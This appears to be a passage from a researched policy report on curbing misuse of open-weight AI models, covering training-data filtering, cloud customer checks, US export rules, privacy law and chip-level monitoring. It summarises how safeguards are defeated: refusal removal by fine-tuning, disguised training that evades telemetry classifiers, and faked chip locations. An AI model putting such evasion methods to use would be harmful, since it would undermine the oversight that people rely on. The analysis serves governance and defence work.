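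Nobody has established exactly where this level lies. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a 2026 policy paper on open-weight models and biological weapons, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about lab procedures. It also acknowledges that such scores have not translated cleanly into guidance for making a whole weapon. The evidence on hacking is more direct. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

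Several authors conclude that the conditions for release should depend on a model's capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, in which a developer could publish weights after showing that it was safe to do so, and would otherwise restrict or withhold them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. Developers would then keep some control over who gets a model, but one dishonest or careless recipient could make the weights permanently public.

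*Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a neutral position but argues that an immediate ban on open weights is unnecessary, partly because closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years, so their developers could warn of dangers before open models catch up. The argument is mainly about AI systems seizing power, so it applies only partly to human misuse, where a warning helps only if defenders can act on it.

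### What openness offers, and whether safeguards could last

Openness also has benefits, often from the same features that make misuse hard to control. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company. It can adapt the model to its work, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Researchers outside the large companies can study how the model works inside, which some safety research requires. Open-weight models are also often cheaper, which helps attackers as well as legitimate users. For one long hacking test, AISI calculated a cost of about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

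Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, because a security company can adopt a new tool much faster than a small hospital can.

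Openness and safety would conflict less if developers could build safeguards that survived further training. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes a study called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed documents relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. The models scored close to chance on tests of dangerous biology and kept their general abilities. Even after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, the filtered models scored well below models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used in training.

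The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it with the question, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood attacks that combined this method with further training. The models were also small by 2026 standards. Filtering seems better suited to biology, where much of the dangerous information is in a limited set of specialist documents, than to hacking, where attackers use ordinary programming skills.

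A second line of research adds examples of well-behaved AI to the training data. In one study, this cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but persisted through the later stages of ordinary training. That result concerns the model's own behaviour and doesn't show that the effect would survive if a user deliberately retrained the model to help commit a crime.

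*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes work on model safeguards as largely a cycle in which new attacks quickly follow new defences. Open-weight developers are at a particular disadvantage because they have to choose their defences before release, and attackers can then work on the same weights for years.

### American companies and Chinese models

According to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, the best open-weight models are Chinese, while leading Western developers increasingly keep their best models closed. The House chairs' report of 20 November 2026 examines the consequences for the United States. Its main examples, as described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and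 taking inventory. The report attributes the wider use of these models by US companies to low prices, easy customisation and good performance.

The chairs are mostly worried about dependence on a rival state. They compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, recording which models a product contains, and building an American open-weight alternative. A ban on federal contractors would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy. An American model might reduce the dependence, but its developer would lose the same controls once it published the weights.

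Parts of the report are relevant to misuse. The chairs cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to illicitly distill closed American models. If they are right, stricter account checks at closed developers could also slow the progress of open-weight models that anyone can use unchecked.

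### The companies a rule can still reach

US law has little power over a Chinese developer, and the existing federal review may not cover open-weight models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework has so far left out open-source models. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* divides the US government's options into four broad classes. All but the fourth would apply only if the government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk, for instance after standard tests of dangerous capabilities. The author hopes that better safeguards will make them unnecessary. The paper is about biological weapons, but its measures are meant to work against other misuse too, including hacking.

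If the developer is out of reach, a government has to turn to the companies that distribute or run the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on models that fail safety assessments could work. People usually get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these companies. The article answers the objection that only criminals would then have the models by arguing that governments ban guns for good reason despite the same objection.

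A model library can remove a dangerous model and any copies of it whose safeguards have been stripped out. This would stop many casual users, but it wouldn't delete copies that people already have or shut down libraries in other countries.

A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers has much more control over its use than the developer that released the weights. Like the developer of a closed model, it can read requests, add classifiers and ban accounts. It could also refuse to run copies modified to remove refusals. But these checks apply only to that host's customers, and a criminal will look for a host without them. A host in a permissive country could offer a modified copy to anyone with an account, and those users wouldn't need their own chips.

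The remaining option is to control computing power. A downloaded model still needs chips to run, no matter who trained it or how its new owner has changed its refusals. This is the main argument for checks at the compute layer. It is strongest for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. The argument weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less.

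A person without enough chips has to rent them, and a cloud provider can refuse. Under some proposals, the chips themselves would block unapproved models. For now, a provider that rents out bare machines normally can't see which model a customer has loaded, so it has to judge requests mainly by who the customer is and how much computing power they want.

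## Customer checks by cloud providers

Most proposals for checks on cloud customers borrow from the rules for banks, as Feldman and colleagues' plan for biological design tools does. A bank has to verify its customers, find out who owns any company that opens an account, watch transactions, and report anything suspicious to the government. Cloud providers have less reason to do all this on their own, because a working card or a signed contract is usually enough to secure payment and keep out fraud.

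### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how the US government could require similar checks from cloud providers. At the time, US providers didn't have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Egan and Heim wanted the government to learn who was building the most capable models. They also wanted to close a gap in export controls, because a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a restricted chip could still rent one over the internet.

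Only customers above a compute threshold would go through the full check, so most never would. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at the number of operations it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models had needed that much. Providers bill by the chip-hour and know which chips they rent out, so they can calculate the number of operations from a customer's bills without looking at any code. The government would review the threshold regularly and might lower it if better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

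A customer's total compute use builds up over time, so a provider can't always tell in advance who will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim propose that providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and complete the check before the customer reaches it. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use very little compute and frontier developers use an enormous amount. Anyone who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team anyway.

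For the identity check, the provider asks for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. It also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. US financial rules count anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it as a beneficial owner. The provider collects each owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number, and checks the answers against government registries. The customer also says in general terms what it will use the compute for and whether anyone else will rent part of it.

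The obvious way around this step is to use a front company. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury would make front companies easier to spot. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so its register no longer helps identify American front companies.

The provider then compares the customer with the government's description of a high-risk customer. Part of this is a simple search of sanctions lists and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive certain US technology only under licence. Other signs require judgement, such as owners or senior managers with strong ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, large data flows to or from such a country, or a request for far more compute than developers normally use to build a leading model. Nearly all of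 these signs concern foreign connections or very large orders, and a criminal with a small, ordinary domestic company would show none of them.

The provider keeps reviewing the customer after service starts. It looks for new orders that don't fit the stated project, and for usage that resembles training when the customer said it would only run a finished model. A customer could also split a large project among several providers, much as people split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, so providers would need to share information about their customers. US competition law may restrict this sharing between rivals, so Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance. They also suggest cryptographic methods that let providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

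If a customer matches the high-risk description, the provider would report the customer to the government. Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Department of Commerce to run the scheme. The unit could investigate customers, make spot checks and order a provider to pause or end service. They also recommended substantial fines for providers that deliberately broke the rules.

Refusing service is more flexible than banning chip sales. A government can't recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, but a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would lose US companies business and encourage China to build its own supply. They would instead require organisations on the Entity List to get a licence before renting compute above the threshold.

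Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme "would not capture all AI models being developed or used by malicious actors". Even in 2023, some specialised models that needed little compute raised concerns about biochemical weapons or made targeted hacking easier. A threshold low enough to include every AI model would burden the whole industry and produce too much information to be useful, so they leave these dangers to other safeguards. They also set aside inference, where much of the misuse happens.

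They did suggest a second tier to reach smaller customers. Providers would run a simple identity check on every cloud customer and reserve the full investigation for those near the threshold. The simple check could do more against ordinary misuse, though providers would learn little from it beyond a customer's name.

### What providers could do with the information

In 2024 Heim and colleagues described four roles for a compute provider. As a securer, it protects its machines and everything on them, so that thieves can't steal a model's weights. This helps prevent misuse because a developer loses control of a closed model that is stolen, just as it does of one that is published. As a record keeper, the provider stores selected information about who used how much compute. As a verifier, it confirms customers' identities and some facts about their work. As an enforcer, it restricts customers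 who break the rules or refuses to serve them.

Record keeping may be the most useful of these roles against small-scale misuse, because the provider doesn't have to recognise a crime while it is happening. Suppose investigators trace an attack on a hospital to an internet address in a data centre. The provider can look up which account was renting the machine at the time. If it verified the customer properly, investigators can identify a person, or at least a company with real owners. If the attacker signed up with a stolen card or broke into someone else's account, investigators may get no further.

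Cloud providers depend on others to write the rules they enforce. Heim and colleagues give the example of a provider that refuses to serve an AI developer that has no licence. The United States has no such licence, so a provider there has to rely on its own terms of service, sanctions law or a direct order.

Heim and colleagues count companies that supply compute to themselves as compute providers, so that an AI company can't escape the rules by calling its use internal. They exclude services that offer access to ready-made models. This exclusion matters for misuse of open-weight models, because someone who uses one through a hosting company is that company's customer, and the cloud provider that rents chips to the host may never learn about that person.

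### The customer-identification rule of 2024

The US government had begun work on a broader identity check before Egan and Heim published their scheme. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The order aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American machines for their attacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report some foreign training runs.

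The department published a proposed rule covering both on 29 January 2024. Every US provider, including US resellers, would have needed a written programme for identifying customers that was adapted to its own risks, according to *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. The proposal also set requirements for foreign resellers.

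Providers would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer if they had "knowledge" that it could result in training a large model with potential uses in malicious hacking. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness of a high probability that a deal could have this result. The government could infer that awareness from wilful blindness, so a provider couldn't have avoided the duty by deliberately not asking.

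Of the main US measures, this one came closest to a check on misuse. It was aimed at hackers, and it would have checked foreign customers' identities regardless of how much compute they used. But it would have left out Americans, and it could only have worked if foreign customers couldn't easily pass as American.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order. No final rule appears to have followed, so there still seems to be no general federal duty to verify everyone who rents chips. Microsoft's December 2026 proposal would at least partly fill that gap.

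### The turn to export controls

US policy has since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. This used to be legal in most cases. The Commerce Department's export-control agency concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy American chips and rent them to a company in China that couldn't import them.

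The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate chip rental directly. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, when the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It adds remote access to the activities that export law covers. The bill sets no compute threshold and lists no customer checks, so its effect would depend on the department's rules. In principle, these could cover a foreign hacker who rents chips in Virginia, but not an American who does the same.

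The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, records the vote as 369 to 22. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate bill of the same name in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

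The Remote Access Security Act may pass as part of the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported on 3 December that the committee's chair had signalled support for adding several bills on chip sales to China. A few days later, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) quoted Senator Jim Banks as saying that the defence bill included export-control legislation from McCormick. The Act's inclusion is likely but uncertain, because neither report names it.

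Without waiting for Congress, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It still regulates the movement of chips, but it now takes into account who will use them remotely. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

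The rule also applies after delivery. If an overseas data centre later starts renting a significant amount of compute to one of these companies, it needs its own licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one. The government will decide each application individually. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

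To comply with the rule, chip exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, much as Egan and Heim proposed. They do this to establish where the owners are based, which matters far more under the rule than the purpose of the customer's work. The rule covers a Chinese carmaker that uses enough chips, even if it only designs batteries with them, but not a gang in Ohio that uses the same number to write malware.

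The agency justifies the rule partly by the danger that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyber-espionage and disinformation. People who misuse AI can cause some of the same harms, but the rule addresses those harms only when the user is a company from a listed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

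A January 2026 rule makes customer checks a condition for buying chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. Applicants have to describe how the recipient will verify its customers and keep military and weapons-related users from accessing the chips remotely. They also have to list intended cloud customers in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The recipient may be a Chinese company under pressure from its own government, so the US government relies on checks it can't easily verify.

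### How much compute the November rule allows

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount of compute as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the measure of chip power in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

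*989 × 16 = 15,824.*

Dividing the threshold by this figure shows how many chips it allows:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.*

A data centre could therefore give Chinese companies access to up to 758 H100s without needing a licence under this provision. The limit applies to the combined total across data centres that an operator has linked to work as one, so operators can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several connected buildings.

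Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, and that each exported H200 results in the loss of 1.7 times its own processing performance in B200s. These figures imply that a B200 is about 2.3 times (1.7 ÷ 0.75) as powerful as an H200, which matches the H100 in processing speed. A B200 then has a TPP of about 36,000, and roughly 333 of them reach the threshold.

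The threshold is stricter than an exemption in the January 2025 rule, which the agency has now formally rescinded. The exemption would have let a buyer receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26,900,000 each year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. This equals about 1,700 H100s.

But even the new threshold is far above what most misuse requires. The table compares it with other uses of H100s or similar chips. The figure for Kimi K3, the open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, covers only the memory needed to hold the weights, assuming one byte per parameter and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip.

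| Use | Chips | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a hosted model for help | 0 | 0% |
| Removing the refusals from one of Meta's open-weight models | 1 | 0.1% |
| Holding one copy of Kimi K3 | 35 | 5% |
| Reaching the threshold | 758 | 100% |
| Training GPT-4 in 39 days | 20,000 | 2,600% |

A customer just below the threshold could run about 20 copies of Kimi K3 at once. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the price Sastry and colleagues used, 758 H100s would cost about $3 million a month, which is more than most criminals could afford. Someone who rented eight chips for a weekend would pay a little over $2,000 and use about 1% of the allowance.

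The threshold also allows customers to train small specialised models. At 30% of their top speed, 758 H100s would take nearly three years to train GPT-4. The protein model AlphaFold 2 needed fewer than 10²³ operations, which the same chips could complete in about five days. Training a dangerous biological model of similar size would therefore fall well below the threshold.

TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long a customer uses them, so a Chinese company could stay just below the threshold for years. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider adds up all the operations a customer has used, so a customer who keeps renting chips would eventually trigger the check. Both measures are reasonable ways to find large developers, but they would miss a person who rents a few dozen chips to run a downloaded model.

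### Finding ten customers in a million

A government could make providers check every customer and look for signs of misuse. As with developers' classifiers, most alarms would be false, because nearly all customers are honest. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of them malicious, and its check flags all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. That would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one in a thousand flagged customers would be malicious. At two hours each, the reviews would occupy about 11 people for a year.

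A classifier that wrongly flags a request blocks one answer, but a cloud provider that wrongly suspends a customer could shut down a company's website or a hospital's booking system. The provider therefore has to review each case carefully before acting, and a malicious customer can keep working during the review.

A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same 1% error rate, it would cut the false alarms to about 100, and one in 11 of the customers still flagged would be malicious. In practice, the mistakes often overlap. An honest start-up with foreign investors may also have foreign managers and send a lot of data abroad, so several checks could flag it for the same underlying reason.

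If the provider instead examined only its thousand largest customers, it would expect ten false alarms. A compute threshold works roughly this way, and it suits a search for frontier developers, who are bound to be among the largest customers. But the provider would miss all ten malicious customers if each rented eight chips.

Real attackers also try to look ordinary, so it is generous to assume that the check flags all ten. But the example leaves out the benefit of deterrence. Some people would not sign up if they had to give their real names, and a count of flagged customers doesn't include them.

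### Privacy and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, not against checks a cloud provider runs for its own business reasons. But if a law forces the provider to search, a court may treat it as the government's agent. Customers' protection then depends on what the provider examines.

The law gives the least protection to names, ownership documents and bills. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's own records. Two years earlier, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, it had upheld record-keeping duties for banks and a requirement to report large domestic transactions. Egan and Heim's scheme closely resembles these duties, since the provider would rely on identity documents and information it already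 needs for billing.

Detailed usage logs are a harder case. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's mobile-phone location records, even though the phone company holds them. The Court stressed how much these records reveal about someone's private life. Records of rented chips usually reveal much less, but a court might treat them like location records if the government collected years of detailed logs about individuals.

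Customers' strongest claim to privacy is over their code and data. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of a customer's messages. A law that made cloud providers read every customer's files for signs of misuse would face the same objection on a much larger scale.

Providers can also object on their own behalf. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced a penalty. A law that gave officials instant access to cloud providers' customer records might fail for the same reason, so giving providers the chance to seek such a review would be safer.

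Foreign customers may have less protection under the Fourth Amendment. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not cover a search by US agents of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A rule limited to foreign customers, like the one proposed in 2024, could therefore avoid some of the constitutional dispute. Heim and colleagues would extend record keeping to American customers who use compute at the frontier, to help the government find dangers that arise at home. Most of these customers would be companies, and the records would mainly show who they are and how much compute they use, so the loss of privacy would be modest. It would be much greater if the government required records on everyone who rents a chip.

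Supporters of customer checks can fairly argue that a provider doesn't have to read anything private to carry them out. But the information that is easiest to collect lawfully reveals little about what a customer intends to do. A provider that has only a name and a bill for eight chips can't tell whether the customer is testing a hospital's security or attacking it.

### Encryption, resellers and providers abroad

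Some providers offer confidential computing, which uses the hardware to hide a customer's data even from the provider. The provider can still check the customer's identity and count chip-hours. Egan and Heim add that the provider knows how it connected the chips, because customers specify this when they order, and that the arrangement can give some indication of whether they plan to train a model or run one. But a provider can't easily confirm what a customer says the work is for, and checking such claims requires other technical methods.

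Resellers, which rent compute in bulk and divide it among their own customers, make identity checks harder. The cloud provider may see only one large company whose documents are in order, while hundreds of people it has never checked use the machines. Egan and Heim propose that the provider also investigate its customer's customers where relevant. The November 2026 rule covers both direct and indirect access to compute. Both approaches depend heavily on the reseller's honesty, and a malicious customer only has to find one careless reseller.

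A provider can threaten to cut off a reseller that doesn't check its customers. This gives the reseller a strong reason to cooperate, but carrying out the threat would also harm the reseller's honest customers. Providers may therefore hesitate to cut off a reseller over a single case, especially when the reseller brings in a lot of money.

Customers can also move to providers in countries without such checks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. US technology companies own most of them, so a US rule could reach many sites abroad. But Egan and Heim expect customers who value privacy to move to less regulated countries in the long run, and urge the United States to agree on common standards with its allies. Heim and colleagues say the success of their oversight scheme depends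 on several countries adopting it.

The US government can put pressure on other countries because they want American chips. Egan and Heim proposed starting with diplomacy and keeping export restrictions in reserve. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion could already face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. These threats concern access by companies from China and other listed countries. To use similar pressure against ordinary misuse, a government would have to persuade other countries to police thousands of small providers, because a few dozen chips fit in almost any data centre.

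### Costs for small providers

Large cloud companies already have compliance departments, while a small hosting company may have a few dozen employees. Suppose a checking programme costs $500,000 a year to run. A provider with 100,000 customers would pay $5 per customer, and one with 1,000 customers would pay $500. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a small provider could run a simpler programme or buy identity checks from a specialist company. But some of the cost is fixed, which would favour the largest providers.

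The 2024 proposal raised this problem because it covered so many businesses. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the proposal's requirements potentially burdensome. They pointed out that its definition of cloud infrastructure included services that speed up websites, relay internet traffic or look up domain names. Such services can be useful to hackers, but most have little to do with running AI models. The i2Coalition, an industry group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, responded to the proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

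Egan and Heim largely avoid the problem by setting a high threshold. They expected their scheme to affect only a small number of customers at a few providers that could easily afford it, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The same threshold would exempt the small providers where a person can rent eight chips with a prepaid card.

A narrower rule could require any company, large or small, that rents out advanced AI chips to do a basic identity check, and exempt ordinary web hosting. This would cost less than the 2024 proposal and cover more of the likely misuse than Egan and Heim's threshold. Small providers would still have to pay for the checks, and customers with convincing false papers would still pass them.

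## Checks on workloads and inside chips

A cloud provider that knows only a customer's name and bill can still measure the physical activity of the rented chips, such as how much power they draw. Some proposals would build checks into the chips themselves, which could also cover chips that people own and run privately. Most of this research is meant for monitoring the training of powerful models, often under a treaty between rival states, so much of it bears only indirectly on misuse.

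### Learning about a job without reading it

A large job shows up in a building's electricity use as well as in the provider's billing records. Training the language model BLOOM, for example, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A climate simulation could use as much, so a search for training based on power use alone could raise false alarms. Ansari found no published study of how often this would happen.

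Chip telemetry, which includes automatic readings of temperature, power draw and memory use, gives more detail. Researchers have used it to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to hide the training. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested these methods on disguised jobs. Two studies have since done so.

Both rely on physical differences between training and inference. To answer a question, a chip passes the text through the model once. In training, it also has to work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computing as the first step. If the first step takes *C* operations, training on the same text takes roughly

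*C + 2C = 3C.*

The extra work is unavoidable, because without it the weights don't change.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the powerful B200. The jobs included training, inference, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, the researchers recorded nine readings that the chips already provide. This didn't noticeably slow the jobs, whereas a rival method that uses more detailed measurements makes jobs at least 13 times slower.

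The classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other workloads as training. As with developers' classifiers, a compute provider could reduce false alarms by accepting more missed cases.

Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds, they looked for disguises that fooled the classifier and retrained it on them. They also tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of its training data. It detected 43–87% of the hardest unfamiliar disguises, which the researchers had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Jobs spread over several chips were much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of them.

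These results assume that the readings are genuine. A customer who rents a chip usually can't tamper with them, because the provider controls the underlying machine. Someone who owns the chip could report false readings unless the chip itself prevented it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead measured electricity from outside the chip, using a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 to record 23.4 hours of current. The chip's operator declares in advance what the chip will do, and the verifier records the current during that work. The declared work in this study was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the declared work, so that a sufficiently different current would raise an alarm without the model needing examples of prohibited training.

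The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on recordings with 188 episodes of hidden training, some about five seconds long. It detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm rate is the least certain of these results. The chip was active for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the data can't rule out as many as six false alarms an hour while a model is answering questions. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 55,000 a day in a cluster of 20,000 chips. The study also used a small model of 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't adapt the disguises to the detector.

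The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would notice that mistake, but if the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor may miss hidden training and give no sign of it. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly test the monitor by running their own training.

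An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing undeclared work, and the alarm sounded almost constantly when the chip ran programs that had nothing to do with AI. Such a monitor may suit a treaty under which each country declares all its work and inspectors investigate anything else, but cloud customers don't normally give their provider a list of jobs in advance.

Both methods can distinguish training from inference, but not harmful requests from harmless ones. When a hospital's security tester and an intruder send the same request to the same model, the chips do the same calculations and draw the same current. Most misuse is inference, so a monitor that looks for hidden training would not flag it, even when working as designed.

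Some misuse does involve training, such as removing the refusals from a downloaded model. But one chip can be enough for that, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is weakest on single-chip jobs. Its lowest score, 43%, was for a disguised form of fine-tuning. They regard single-chip jobs as much less important, which is reasonable for a regulator looking for frontier training but not for one concerned with misuse. Most fine-tuning is also harmless, and a shop adapting a model to its customer-service records would look much like a criminal removing refusals.

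Telemetry is more useful for checking what customers say about their work. A provider could use it to confirm that a customer who claims only to run a finished model isn't training one. Without it, a provider using Egan and Heim's customer checks would have to infer this from bills and network connections. Telemetry could also help several providers recognise when a customer has split a large training run among them.

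### Functions built into chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip, or into the basic software its maker supplies with it, that reports on or limits the chip's use. Some would work even when the owner runs the chip in a private building, without a cloud provider.

A chip can report its location through the time its signals take to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

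*distance ≤ speed of light × t ÷ 2.*

A reply after two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals travel through cables more slowly than light does in a vacuum and pass through other equipment on the way. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. A study that Ansari cites estimates that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

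The secret key is the main weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who extracts it from the chip could fake the chip's location. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports an estimate by the research centre CSET that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, which is what export controls require. But the check doesn't show what the chip is doing, so a criminal gang in Ohio with legally bought chips would pass.

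Usage metering would count the operations a chip performs and stop it when it reached an allowance. Chips such as the H100 already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding technical faults and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari describes a stronger design by the researcher James Petrie, with thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Putting 10,000 of them on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would take up at most

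*10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%*

of the total. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few once engineers add protection against physical attacks. A meter would also count harmful and harmless operations alike, so it would mainly help a government enforce compute thresholds.

A third mechanism would limit cluster size by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data about changes to its weights, while users' questions and the model's answers are text, which takes up very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run a text model for users but couldn't efficiently join a much larger training run. The limit may become less effective as training methods improve, since start-ups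 have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

A cluster limit does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because it is designed not to restrict inference. A group of 128 H100s has enough memory for three copies of Kimi K3, and anyone allowed to own the group could ask those copies anything.

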